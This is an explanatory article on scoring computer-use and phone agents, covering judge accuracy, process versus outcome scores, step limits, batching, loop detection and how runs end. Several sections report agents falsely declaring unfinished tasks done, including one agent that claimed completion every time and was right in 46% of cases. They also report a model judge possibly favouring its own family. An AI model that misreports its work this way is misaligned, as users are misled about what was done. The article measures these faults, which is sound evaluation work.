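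The headline score counts a task only if the agent completed every subgoal that the human annotators had marked as feasible. The share of feasible subgoals completed appears separately and ranks the agents differently. The last column of the table uses the earlier formula to estimate credit on unfinished tasks, with this share as *P*. The estimates are rough because they treat the share as an average over tasks.

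| Agent | Tasks finished (*S*) | Subgoals completed (*P*) | Estimated progress on unfinished tasks (*U*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 86.7% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 85.6% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 93.1% | 73% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.8% | 92.8% | 75% |

Opus 5 finished 231 tasks and Sol 228, a gap small enough that their order could easily change in a second run. The contrast between Opus 4.8 and Terra is firmer. Terra finished 21 fewer tasks than Opus 4.8, but its subgoal completion rate was six points higher.

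Averaging can produce such a reversal because a missed subgoal lowers the average progress score by the same amount wherever it occurs, while a failed task lowers the success rate by the same amount however many subgoals it contains. For example, two hypothetical agents might each attempt ten tasks with ten subgoals apiece.

| | Finished tasks | Each unfinished task | Success rate | Subgoals completed |
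|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 8 | 2 of 10 subgoals | 80% | 84% |
| Agent Y | 7 | 9 of 10 subgoals | 70% | 97% |

Agent X misses 16 subgoals, all in two tasks. Agent Y misses only three, but each is in a different task, so it fails three tasks that were otherwise complete. Opus 5 resembles X, and Sol resembles Y. Because the subgoals build on one another, an agent that gets stuck on the fourth of nine also misses the remaining five. Opus 5's low progress on unfinished tasks therefore does not necessarily mean that it made many mistakes.

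The GPT models' high subgoal scores may also reflect favouritism, because the judge is GPT-5.6 Sol and the top three places on subgoals go to Sol and its two smaller siblings, Terra and Luna. Wang and colleagues consider this risk and cite as evidence against it that Sol ranks itself below four Claude models on finished tasks. That is only partly reassuring, since a judge could score individual subgoals too highly and still find one missing in many tasks. Better evidence against favouritism is that Sol credits 78.9% of its own steps with progress, compared with 89.6% of Opus 4.8's. A judge from another company would settle the question, but the requests can contain hundreds of screenshots, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted them.

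### Which of the judge's verdicts hold up

The human labels make it possible to test Sol on each kind of verdict. Most of the figures below are macro-F1 scores. F1 combines the share of a judge's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. Macro-F1 averages the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no", so the rarer answer counts as much as the more common one. The last row is a percentage of subgoals.

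| Verdict | Human reviewer | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal a step is aimed at | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Whether the subgoal is feasible | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Whether the step made progress | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Whether the step completed the subgoal | 97.6 | 94.3 |
| Whether the run completed the subgoal at all | 95.6% | 94.1% |

Sol is nearly as good as a person at recognising a completed subgoal, and the progress score depends on that judgement. Over many tasks, random errors of this size mostly cancel out in that score, but they affect the count of finished tasks more, as on OSWorld 2.0. If the errors were independent, Sol would judge all nine or so subgoals correctly in only about 57% of tasks (0.941 to the power 9.2), and a human reviewer in about 66%. The true effect must be smaller, because errors probably cluster in the difficult tasks and many would leave the result unchanged. Still,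 a one-point lead on finished tasks could easily come from the judge's errors.

Feasibility is the weakest verdict. People marked the subgoal as infeasible in 15.3% of cases, so a judge that always marked it as feasible would get a macro-F1 of about 46, not far below Sol's 61.9. Sol marked only 5.1% of cases as infeasible, so it identified at most a third of those that people did. More reasoning made this worse, as Sol marked 9.7% as infeasible with reasoning switched off. Feasibility is hard to judge because a missing menu option looks the same as one that the agent hasn't found yet. OSWorld-Pro avoids most of the effect of these errors by taking feasibility from the human labels. A benchmark without such labels would have to rely on the judge.

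Progress is also hard to judge, because a single step can both help and hurt. If an agent adds a function to a program and introduces a bug in the same step, a judge could reasonably say that the step made progress or that it didn't. The annotators' guidelines also say that checking work usually doesn't count as progress unless it uncovers a problem. So an agent that reopens a file to make sure it saved properly will have a lower share of productive steps than one that doesn't check.

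Scores for single steps are therefore much less reliable than scores for subgoals. On OSWorld-Pro, Sol judged that 86.5% of Opus 5's steps made progress, against 85.5% for Claude Sonnet 5, but a one-point gap means very little. A large gap can still be informative. Only 39.0% of Minimax M3's clicks made progress, compared with 92.5% for Opus 4.8, and the recordings confirm that Minimax often clicks beside the intended button. Unreliable step scores are a bigger problem when training an agent with a reward for each step, because the agent would learn from the judge's mistakes thousands of times.

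### Separate scores for the agent's conduct and the result

Better judging won't settle how to score a milestone that the agent couldn't have reached. For example, when an online shop requires a login before anything can go into the basket and the user has supplied no password, the basket will stay empty even if the agent does everything right.

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, propose two scores for such a run. The *process score* measures how well the agent carried out the task under the circumstances. It comes from a checklist in which each criterion is worth a number of points:

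process score = points earned / points available, over the criteria that apply.

The *outcome score* is yes if a reasonable user would consider the task done, and no otherwise. In the three invented runs below, the agent's task is to add a particular kettle, in blue, to the basket. Finding the kettle earns four points, choosing blue earns three, and adding it to the basket earns three.

| Run | Process score | Outcome |
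|---|---|---|
| Finds the kettle, chooses blue, meets the login wall | 10/10 | Fail |
| Finds the kettle, chooses red, adds it to the basket | 7/10 | Fail |
| Finds the kettle, chooses blue, adds it to the basket | 10/10 | Pass |

The first run gets full marks because the obstacle was outside the agent's control. Rosset and colleagues treat CAPTCHAs, sold-out products and closed businesses the same way, but they deduct points for choosing the wrong product, claiming success without evidence or giving up after a single failed attempt. The second run loses three points for the red kettle. It keeps its points for using the basket correctly, because an agent should not lose points for the same mistake again under every later heading.

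Unrequested side effects count against both scores. If the agent also buys a warranty, the outcome is almost always a failure, and the process score falls more the more serious the extra purchase was.

### Checklists tied to evidence

Both scores depend on the checklist and on how the judge fills it in. Rosset and colleagues found that language models tend to invent requirements that the user never stated, which lowers the score of an agent that did the job. A model that writes the checklist and marks the run in the same request also tailors the criteria to what the agent did. Their judge, the Universal Verifier, therefore writes the checklist from the task alone.

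The judge then rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant few for that criterion, so it can still take into account a price that was visible for only one step of a long run. It also marks the checklist twice, once from the agent's actions and once with the screenshots. If the agent's account conflicts with the screenshots, the judge relies on the screenshots.

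Rosset and colleagues found that the Universal Verifier wrongly passed between 1% and 8% of failed runs, while two earlier judges for web tasks, WebJudge and WebVoyager, wrongly passed at least 22% and 45%, respectively. The Universal Verifier's agreement with people reached a Cohen's κ of about 0.7 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), which is about as well as people agree with each other. Better checklists alone accounted for roughly half of the improvement in κ during development.

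Some criteria don't apply to every run. If a user wants organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has no organic, only one of the two criteria applies, and the Universal Verifier leaves the other out of the sum. A benchmark could also let the judge abstain when the screenshots don't show whether a criterion was met. The AndroidLens judge, however, must answer 1 or 0 and may not assume anything the screenshots don't show, so missing evidence counts as failure.

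Suppose a judge checks the seven states of the flight search and finds four met, one unmet and two unclear. Counting the unclear states as failures gives 4/7, or 57%. Counting them as met gives 6/7, or 86%. Leaving them out gives 4/5, or 80%, but that would reward an agent for leaving little evidence, as an agent that batches its actions does by producing fewer screenshots. It is safer to publish the range from 57% to 86% and the number of states on which the judge abstained. A person can then check those states, which is far less work than reviewing whole runs.

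### Credit when the agent is not to blame

Developers have good reason to want the process score. Live websites change, and without it an agent that happened to meet more login walls would look less capable than its rivals. In training, a zero for correct behaviour would make the model less likely to repeat it.

The user with the empty basket sees it differently. The three kettle runs average a process score of 90%, but only one delivered the kettle. A company that advertised the 90% would badly mislead customers about what they would get.

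Deciding whether an agent is to blame is also difficult. The agent may have overlooked a guest checkout that would have avoided the shop's login wall. The judge has to determine whether another way existed, which is the feasibility question on which GPT-5.6 Sol did worst. A judge that shared Sol's tendency to rate everything as feasible would blame agents for obstacles they couldn't pass, while a more lenient judge would excuse agents that gave up too soon. Rosset and colleagues tested web tasks and a different judge, so Sol's error rates needn't carry over, but their judge has to make the same kind of decision.

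OSWorld-Pro's headline score also includes a form of this credit. It requires only the feasible subgoals, so a task can count as finished without everything the user asked for.

Publishing both scores avoids most of these problems, as long as nobody averages them. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes on 100 shopping tasks, but a login wall blocks 20 of them. Its process score is 100% and its outcome rate is 80%. Someone deciding whether to use the agent needs the outcome rate. The developer can see from both scores that fixing the 20 failures requires account access rather than a better model.

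## Limits on the number of steps

Benchmarks set a step budget because an agent that meets a login wall may keep tapping the same button indefinitely instead of reporting the problem and stopping. The budget also limits the cost of an evaluation, since 108 tasks at 500 steps each can take at most 54,000 steps. Finally, it makes comparisons between agents fairer, because an agent with more steps has more chances to recover from its mistakes. On OSWorld-Verified, OpenAI's o3 finished 9.1% of the tasks when allowed 15 steps per task and 23.0% when allowed 100, according to Yutori's copy of the official results.

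### Failing the run or scoring what is there

Some benchmarks count a run that reaches the step limit as a failure, whatever the agent has done. Others stop the agent and check the device as usual. Suppose the limit for the dentist appointment task is 20 steps, and an agent saves a correct event at step 8 but then keeps opening and closing the calendar until it reaches the limit. This run fails under the first rule and passes under the second.

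MobileBench-OL uses the first rule. Wu and colleagues report how often the benchmark fails a run that has met every condition, which they call "overdue termination", so the rule's effect can be estimated. On 340 tasks in less common apps, the framework Mobile-Agent-V2 succeeded in 33.5% and the model UI-TARS-7B in 32.9%. Mobile-Agent-V2 had no overdue runs, while UI-TARS had them in 6.5% of tasks. If those runs counted as successes, UI-TARS would reach 39.4% and lead by almost six points. Its score might be slightly lower under a check of the final state, because an agent can meet a condition and later undo its work.

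Automatic failure makes sense for a product, because a user who is never told that the job is done has to keep waiting or check. Scoring the state is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether the agent can operate the apps at all.

A run that reaches the step limit can still earn partial credit under either rule. MobileBench-OL reports the share of conditions met, and *OSWorld 2.0* credits whatever is in place when the run ends. A benchmark could also give interrupted runs no credit, but its scores would then not distinguish a run that nearly finished from one that made no progress.

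Tight step limits favour agents that save their work early. With a limit of seven steps, the clean eight-step run at the dentist appointment fills in the form but stops before saving the event. It gets no credit for any of the five fields in the final state, although it has reached five of the six milestones. An agent that saved the event with only a title, and then reopened it to add the rest, would keep some credit at the same limit.

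### One limit for all tasks, or one for each

The simplest limit is one number for the whole benchmark. Cao and colleagues allowed 50 steps in their live runs of AndroidLens, many OSWorld-Verified entries use 100, and OSWorld 2.0 uses 500. MobileBench-OL instead sets each task's limit at three times the number of steps in a human reference solution.

The table shows how many steps each method leaves for mistakes in a short task and a long one.

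| Reference steps | Spare steps with a limit of 50 | Threefold limit | Spare steps with the threefold limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 44 | 18 | 12 |
| 30 | 20 | 90 | 60 |

If each mistake adds two steps, one for the wrong tap and one to undo it, the fixed limit allows 22 mistakes in the short task and 10 in the long one. The threefold limit allows 6 mistakes in the short task and 30 in the long one, or one per reference step.

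Suppose, as a simple model, that 75% of an agent's steps bring it one step closer to the goal and 25% take it one step further away. On average it advances half a step each time, so it needs about 12 steps for the short task and 60 for the long one. The next table gives the probability that it finishes within each limit, including a limit of twice the number of reference steps.

| Reference steps | Limit of 50 | Twice the reference | Three times the reference |
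|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | over 99% | 68% | 89% |
| 30 | 27% | 58% | 97% |

The agent is equally accurate in both tasks, but with a limit of 50 it almost always finishes the short one and usually fails the long one. A reader who saw only those two results might conclude that the agent loses track of long tasks. The threefold limit removes most of this difference. It is still somewhat harder on the short task, because two or three early mistakes use up a large share of the allowance, while good and bad luck have more time to even out over the 30 steps of the long task.

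The disadvantage of proportional limits is that someone has to produce a reference solution for every task, and a poor one gives that task the wrong limit. A fixed limit avoids this work and does little harm if it is far above what the longest task needs, but the same limit leaves less room on some benchmarks than on others. *MobileWorld* (Kong, Zhang et al., 2025), which introduces a benchmark of 201 phone tasks, reports that an agent framework running GPT-5 needed 27.8 steps on average, compared with 14.3 on AndroidWorld. A limit of 50 is 3.5 times the AndroidWorld average but only 1.8 times the MobileWorld average.

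### AndroidWorld's limits in practice

AndroidWorld sets a separate step limit for each task. Rawles and colleagues allowed about twice as many steps as a person typically needs. An agent gets 12 steps to record an audio clip, and 20 if it also has to save the clip under a given name. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026), which used these limits in its tests, describes each one as ten times the task's AndroidWorld complexity score.

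Many runs that would otherwise succeed fail under limits this tight. In *ScopeAct*, Zhang (2026) ran a new phone agent and ten others on three versions of each of the 116 tasks, with up to 100 actions and 30 minutes per attempt. Zhang then rescored the same trajectories, counting only successes within AndroidWorld's own limits, which have a median of 12 actions. ScopeAct's success rate fell from 96.3% to 81.0%, and the best result among the other agents fell from 92.8% to 79.3%.

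The limit doesn't account for all of that drop, because the first score came from a corrected evaluator and the second from the original. The agents were also allowed far more actions during their runs than the 12 permitted by the second score. An agent designed for a 12-action limit might skip some of its checks to save steps.

Some published results come from agents that the step limit doesn't constrain. The framework in *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) carries out the whole task inside what AndroidWorld counts as a single step, so it never reaches the benchmark's limit. Each run is instead capped at 30 minutes, after which it counts as a failure, or 400 steps of the framework's own program. In 35 of 193 successful runs (18.1%), the first version of the system used more taps, swipes and other device actions than AndroidWorld's budget allows. Its success rate was therefore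 measured under different conditions from that of an agent held to the budget, even though the tasks are the same.

### OSWorld 2.0 at 150, 300 and 500 steps

Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard lists results at three step limits, so readers can see how the same model's results change as its budget grows. The partial scores match those in Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026). In the table, Claude Opus 4.7 takes one action per step, while GPT-5.5 can batch its actions.

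| Limit | Opus 4.7: success | Opus 4.7: partial score | GPT-5.5: success | GPT-5.5: partial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 steps | 4.6% | 20.3% | 13.0% | 46.7% |
| 300 steps | 13.0% | 39.8% | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| 500 steps | 13.9% | 49.1% | 13.0% | 49.5% |

Opus 4.7 finishes 5 of the 108 tasks with a limit of 150 steps, 14 with 300 and 15 with 500. GPT-5.5 finishes 14 at every limit. GPT-5.5's nine-task lead at 150 steps disappears at 300, which is hard to attribute to chance. Opus 4.7's one-task lead at 500 is too small to make it the better agent. GPT-5.5 has the higher partial score at every limit, but by only 0.4 points at 500 steps.

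The two models' typical run lengths explain the pattern. At the 500-step limit, GPT-5.5 averages 95 steps per task and Opus 4.7 averages 318. A 150-step limit therefore stops a typical Opus run before it is halfway through but does not affect most GPT-5.5 runs. The leaderboard costs also suggest that GPT-5.5 rarely goes past step 300, since its full set of runs cost about $2,750 at both the 300-step and 500-step limits.

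Even 500 steps may not be enough for every model. Yuan and colleagues labelled the runs in which the step or time budget substantially limited the agent. There were 34 such runs out of 108 for MiniMax M3, 26 for Opus 4.7 and 13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only one for GPT-5.5.

Between 300 and 500 steps, Opus 4.7 finished only one more task, but its partial score rose by 9.3 points. By the earlier formula, its average credit on unfinished tasks was 16% at 150 steps, 31% at 300 and 41% at 500. So during the last 200 steps the agent was still making progress on tasks it did not complete, which the success rate does not count.

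Lower limits also affect the longest tasks most. Agents averaged between 301 and 450 steps on 18.9% of the tasks that take a person under half an hour, and on 42.9% of those that take a person more than two hours.

### What batching does to a step limit

In this comparison, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 differ both as models and in how they issue actions. The runs at the 500-step limit show how much the way of issuing actions can matter.

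| Agent | Actions per task | Steps per task | Actions per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, one action per step | 318 | 318 | 1.0 |
| Opus 4.7, batched | 597 | 161 | 3.7 |
| Opus 4.8, batched | 482 | 103 | 4.7 |
| GPT-5.5, batched | 150 | 95 | 1.6 |

With batching, Opus 4.7 took an average of 597 actions per task. Without batching, each step is one action, so the 500-step limit would cut off a run of that length. At the batched average of 3.7 actions per step, the same limit allows about 1,860 actions. Opus 4.7 finished 18.2% of the tasks with batching and 13.9% without, while its partial score stayed at about 49%. The higher action limit may have helped, but so may other effects of batching, such as having fewer old screenshots in the history.

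The leaderboard has no results for batched Opus 4.7 at 150 or 300 steps, so it is unknown how much of GPT-5.5's early lead comes from batching. Batching probably doesn't explain the whole lead, because GPT-5.5 averaged only 150 actions per task. Even at one action per step, its average run would have taken about half as many steps as Opus 4.7's.

Counting actions doesn't fully correct for this either, because a whole script can count as one action. GPT-5.5 acts by writing code, and it worked mainly through scripts, files and application data in 77 of its 108 runs, compared with 15 for Opus 4.7.

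Phone agents have similar shortcuts. *Coati* (Ying, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in which a large model plans a repeated operation once, and an app on the phone then applies it to each matching item in a list without calling the model again. If the list has 60 items, an evaluator could reasonably count one step or 60. Under a 50-step limit, the agent could finish the list only if the evaluator counted the whole operation as one step.

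### Limits on actions, tokens, time and money

No single unit gives all agents the same resources. Each limit controls one thing and leaves others free.

| Limit on | What it constrains | What an agent can still use freely |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | How often the agent looks at the screen and responds | Actions in each batch, and reasoning before each step |
| Actions | Operations on the device, batched or not | Reasoning, extra model calls, and long scripts if each counts as one action |
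| Tokens | Reading and writing by the models | Waiting time, and expensive models |
| Time | How long the user waits | Money, for example on faster or parallel model calls |
| Money | The bill | Time, and any model that the agent's developer runs without a fee |

A step limit controls spending only weakly. With the same 500-step limit on OSWorld 2.0, an average task cost about $72 with batched Opus 4.8 and $26 with GPT-5.5, although the two took similar numbers of steps. An action limit has a similar problem with agents that use two models. Zhang's agent calls its large model only about five times per task and uses a small, cheap model for most taps, but an action limit counts every tap equally, whichever model chose it.

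Users care about how long a task takes, but time limits also count delays unrelated to the agent. OSWorld 2.0's framework pauses for three seconds after every action. For batched Opus 4.7, these pauses add up to about 30 minutes per task, which would use up half of a one-hour limit. Slow responses from the model provider could have a similar effect.

Money is the easiest unit for a buyer to interpret, but prices change, so a run that fits within $10 this year might have cost $30 last year. Zhang also counts self-hosted models as free because no provider charges for them, so a money limit that used this accounting would ignore the cost of hardware and never stop such a model.

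For most benchmarks, it makes sense to set a generous step limit to stop runaway runs, and a second limit on whichever resource is scarce for the intended user, such as time. Zhang's longer test does this with limits of 100 actions and 30 minutes. If the step limit stops many runs of one agent and hardly any of another, as on OSWorld 2.0, the benchmark should publish the number of stopped runs for each agent next to the scores.

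### Success as a function of the limit

Any single limit still hides what would have happened at another. A success-by-budget curve shows this directly. For a limit of *b* steps and a benchmark of *N* tasks, its height is

*S*(*b*) = (number of tasks the agent passes within *b* steps) / *N*.

The official OSWorld-Verified results include a few agents at several limits, enough for a rough curve.

| Agent | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
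|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGLM-OS-9B (September 2025 version) | 46.9% | 48.0% | not listed |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 29.7% | 34.1% | 34.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.1% | 35.8% | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% |

AutoGLM-OS-9B, a small specialised model that can write code as well as click, beats Claude Sonnet 4.5 by four points at 15 steps but loses by ten at 50. The ranking of OpenCUA-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reverses, by smaller margins. A user who wants quick results on simple jobs should therefore choose a different agent from a user who can let one work for an hour, and a table that reports results at only one step limit would mislead one of them.

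If an agent's curve is still rising at the highest limit, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's is, a larger budget would probably produce more successes. A flat curve means that extra steps don't help. OSWorld-MCP, a version of OSWorld in which agents can also call software tools directly, reports results for seven agents at limits of 15 and 50 steps. Six of them gained between about five and eight points from the higher limit. The seventh, Qwen2.5-VL, fell from 15.8% to 14.8%, even though its average number of steps rose from 13.5 to 37.2.

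Such curves are rare for current models. The official OSWorld-Verified results list Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 only at 100 steps. Epoch AI charts *OSWorld 2.0* at 500 steps and gives each run's step budget and tool setting only in its data download.

A curve can take almost no extra work to produce. If a benchmark already runs each task to a high limit and counts a success only when the agent declares that it has finished, it only needs to record the step at which each successful run stopped. A run that succeeded at step 140 counts as a success at a limit of 150 but not at 100. Zhang's second scoring of the AndroidWorld runs applies the same idea to a single lower limit for each task.

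Curves for partial scores, and curves under the rule that scores whatever state the agent has reached, take more work because the evaluator has to examine the device as it stood at each limit. The evaluator can either pause the run or save a copy of the machine to check later. On OSWorld 2.0, the copy has to include the test websites as well as the desktop, and the evaluator has to pay to run the judge model again at each limit.

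Running the agent separately at every limit is expensive. On the OSWorld 2.0 leaderboard, Opus 4.7's runs cost about $1,030 at 150 steps, $2,470 at 300 and $3,870 at 500, where each of the 108 tasks cost $35.80. All three sets would cost about $7,400, nearly twice as much as the longest set alone. Separate runs also add noise to the comparison between limits. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 43.9% at 50 steps and 41.4% at 100. It may have spoiled some finished work in the extra steps, but ordinary variation between two single runs could easily produce a gap of that size.

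Separate runs for each step limit are worth the money when the agent is told its limit. An agent with 15 steps left may save at once and skip its checks, and cutting off a run with a 500-step limit can't reproduce that behaviour.

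## Loops, early stopping and late stopping

A step limit ends a run in which the agent keeps tapping an unresponsive button, but only after the agent has wasted every remaining step. It doesn't prevent an agent from stopping too soon and reporting an unfinished task as done. Some agent frameworks therefore check for loops during the run, and some benchmarks record how each run ended.

### What counts as a loop

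Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, give an exact test. A step is a repeat if the agent makes a call it has already made, with the same arguments, and gets the same observation back. Let *a*ₜ be the call at step *t*, *o*ₜ the observation it returns, and κ a function that removes differences in formatting. The signature of the step is

*x*ₜ = (κ(*a*ₜ), *o*ₜ),

and the step is a repeat if *x*ₜ equals the signature of any earlier step. A run loops if it contains at least one repeat. In one example, an agent has to count clusters of online servers, using one tool to find an unvisited server and another to mark it as visited. It searches three times without marking anything and gets the same server each time, so the second and third searches are repeats.

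The agents in that paper call software tools and mostly read text replies. On a screen, the same test can miss real repeats and flag steps that aren't repeats. If the phone shows a clock, an agent that taps an unresponsive "Save" button at 14:03 and again at 14:04 gets two different screenshots, so an exact comparison finds no repeat. If the clock is hidden, an agent that has to add two dentist appointments taps the plus button twice and sees the same empty form both times. The test flags the second tap, although the calendar now contains a new event.

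Counting repeated actions without checking the screen doesn't work either, because an agent may need to make the same swipe ten times to read a long page. An agent can also loop from the calendar to the settings, to the home screen and back to the calendar without making the same move twice in a row. The coding framework OpenHands, as Chen and colleagues describe it, considers an agent stuck after four identical actions in a row with identical results, so it would miss this loop. The DeLoop test would catch the loop on the second lap, but only if the screens matched exactly.

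Detectors built for screens therefore allow more repeats. *LocalLSTC* (2026), a framework for agents that run on the user's own machine, blocks a typed command after three repeats with the same result, but a screen action only after five. A separate check skips any screen command that is identical to the two before it.

*CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) compares each proposed action with the last five. It flags a third click in roughly the same place, a third scroll or wait, a third identical text entry or key press, and repeated cycles of two to four actions. These rules also flag a lot of legitimate scrolling, so the agent's own model then checks the screen and recent history to determine whether the run is stuck.

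The small model Qwen3-VL-8B finished an average of 34.8% of OSWorld tasks when the detector required three repeats, 33.0% when it required two, and 32.8% with no detector. Lee and Choi suggest that the two-repeat setting interrupts useful repetition. That is plausible, though the gap between the two settings is under two points and repeated runs vary by about one point.

### What looping costs

In *OSWorld-Human*, a study of how efficiently desktop agents work, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang found that 66% of the steps in tasks that failed after 50 or more steps were wasted on looping. In their example, one part of the agent detects that the last click was in the wrong place. But the planning part repeats the instruction to open the blue folder, and the part that turns this instruction into coordinates returns the same wrong point.

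The 66% applies only to long failures. Suppose an agent has ten failed runs of 60 steps and 90 other runs of 12 steps, and loops only in the long ones. If it wastes 66% of the 600 steps in those ten runs, it wastes 396 steps, or about 24% of the 1,680 steps in all 100 runs.

Other published figures use different denominators and tests. Han, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop, Recover, and Search*, report that without a loop detector, Gemini 3 Flash spent 4.9% of all its steps on OSWorld in loops, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent 3.2%. Lee and Choi counted every step that exactly repeated the action before it, including legitimate scrolling, and got 29.8% for Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and 7.1% for OpenCUA-7B. These figures also come from different agents, so the difference between 66% and 4.9% does not measure progress.

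Runs with loops fail more often. Across six models, Chen and colleagues found that 59.5% of looping runs failed, compared with 33.4% of the others. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 48% and 12%. On desktop tasks, *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) found that failed runs by two small models took 2.5 and 2.8 times as many steps as successful ones, and repeated more actions. These results don't prove that loops cause failure, since a hard task can produce both.

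A training experiment in *DeLoop* comes closer to separating the two. Whenever an agent escaped from a loop, the researchers used the repeated action as a bad example and the action that broke the loop as a good one. After training on these pairs, Qwen3-8B looped in 6.1% of tasks instead of 57.3%, and its average run fell from 15.0 steps to 4.7. Its success rate barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.9%. For this model, looping mainly wasted steps, and without it the agent probably just failed sooner. The success rate of the larger Qwen3-32B rose more, from 37.7% to 44.8%, as its loop rate fell from 38.5% to 12.9%.

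### Breaking a loop before the limit

VLAA-GUI, the framework that Han and colleagues built, has a loop breaker that runs after every action. It applies three tests:

1. If the agent has taken the same action twice in a row with no visible change, it must switch to another way of interacting, such as a keyboard shortcut instead of a click.
2. If the last three screens look alike, it must change its strategy, for example by editing the file with code instead of using the menus.
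3. A separate model reads the recent history and decides whether the agent should keep going or switch. After a "switch", the agent may not use the repeated action in the next step.

The screen comparison is approximate, so a changing clock on the screen won't necessarily hide a loop. The first two tests cover only the last two actions and three screens, so they can't detect an agent that cycles through four different screens, which leaves that case to the third test. They can also interrupt an agent that is sensibly waiting for a slow download.

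A loop breaker acts sooner than a step limit. If an agent starts tapping a dead button at step 9, the first test triggers after step 10, which leaves the agent 90 steps of a 100-step limit to try something else. With the step limit alone, the agent could tap the button 92 times before the run ended.

Han and colleagues measured the effect by removing the loop breaker from the full system.

| Model and benchmark | Step limit | Success with loop breaker | Success without |
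|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, OSWorld | 50 | 63.1% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, OSWorld | 100 | 68.8% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, OSWorld | 50 | 71.1% | 69.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, OSWorld | 100 | 71.7% | 71.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, WindowsAgentArena | 50 | 60.4% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, WindowsAgentArena | 100 | 61.0% | 55.8% |

The gain is larger at 50 steps in all three comparisons, as expected, since 20 wasted steps take up more of a smaller budget. At 100 steps on OSWorld, the loop breaker cut the share of wasted steps from 4.9% to 2.8% for Gemini and from 3.2% to 2.1% for Sonnet. Sonnet rarely looped even without the loop breaker, and its gains in success are small enough to be due to chance.

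Detecting a loop helps only if the agent can then do something different. When Lee and Choi adapted the loop breaker for Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, the agent repeated the same action after 61.5% of the warnings, and success rose only from 35.3% to 37.0%. Their own method prompts the model for four alternative actions and deletes those that would continue the loop. Combined with a check on stopping, this method raised success to 38.8%.

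Wei and colleagues instead hand the task to a stronger model when a small classifier classifies the agent as stuck. The classifier uses the agent's recent reasoning and actions but not the screen itself, so it can't be misled by an on-screen clock.

### Four ways for a run to end

Apart from crashes, most runs end in one of four ways.

| | The agent reports that it has finished | The agent runs to the step limit |
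|---|---|---|
| Goal reached | Correct stop | Late stop |
| Goal not reached | Early stop | Neither finishes nor stops |

An agent that honestly reports it can't do the task doesn't belong in the table, because it makes no false claim. An early stop is often the worst ending for the user, because the agent falsely reports success and hides the failure. A late stop mainly wastes time and money.

*MobileAgentBench* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) and *SPA-BENCH* (Chen, Yuen and colleagues, 2024) introduced rates for these faults on phones. Wu and colleagues report similar rates for MobileBench-OL, but the three papers use different denominators. In the formulas below, *C*, *E* and *L* are the numbers of correct, early and late stops, *X* is the number of runs that neither finish nor stop, and *N* is the number of tasks.

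| Benchmark | Early-stop rate | Late-stop rate | Does a late stop count as a success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileAgentBench | *E* / all failed runs | *L* / (*C* + *L*) | Yes |
| SPA-Bench | *E* / (*C* + *E*) | *L* / (*L* + *X*) | Yes |
| MobileBench-OL | *E* / *N* | *L* / *N* | No |

The SPA-Bench early-stop rate is the most useful for deciding whether to trust an agent, because it gives the share of completion reports that are false. The MobileAgentBench version shows developers how many failures come from stopping too soon. The MobileBench-OL rates, the success rate and the remaining failures together account for every task.

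SeeAct and MobileAgent, two agents from SPA-Bench, show how much the choice matters. Both ran GPT-4o and attempted the same 150 tasks in English-language apps. The published rates are precise enough to calculate the number of runs of each kind.

| | SeeAct | MobileAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct stops | 27 | 49 |
| Early stops | 3 | 6 |
| Late stops | 32 | 9 |
| Neither finished nor stopped | 84 | 86 |
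| Ended by an error | 4 | 0 |
| Success rate, counting late stops | 39.3% | 38.7% |
| Success rate, not counting late stops | 18.0% | 32.7% |
| Late-stop rate by the MobileAgentBench formula | 32/59 = 54.2% | 9/58 = 15.5% |
| Late-stop rate by the SPA-Bench formula | 32/116 = 27.6% | 9/95 = 9.5% |
| Late-stop rate by the MobileBench-OL formula | 32/150 = 21.3% | 9/150 = 6.0% |

SeeAct and MobileAgent have almost the same success rate under the benchmark's own scoring. But SeeAct kept going until it hit the step limit in more than half of its successful runs. If late stops counted as failures, as they do on MobileBench-OL, MobileAgent's success rate would be nearly twice SeeAct's.

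### Equal success with different faults

MobileBench-OL's 2026 results include a similar pair. Mobile-Agent-V2 succeeded on 46.5% of 310 everyday tasks and UI-TARS-7B on 46.8%, a difference of one task.

| | Mobile-Agent-V2 | UI-TARS-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct stops | 144 | 145 |
| Early stops | 166 | 57 |
| Late stops | 0 | 23 |
| Other failures | 0 | 85 |

Mobile-Agent-V2 reported completion every time and was right in 46% of cases. UI-TARS reported completion 202 times and was right in 72% of those cases. Users could rely more on UI-TARS's reports, but would more often be left waiting because the agent never ended its run. On the 60 long tasks, Mobile-Agent-V2 reported completion every time and was right twice.

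Mobile-Agent-V2 needs a better check before it stops, while UI-TARS needs to recognise when it has finished. UI-TARS also needs help with the 85 tasks in which it neither met the conditions nor declared itself done.

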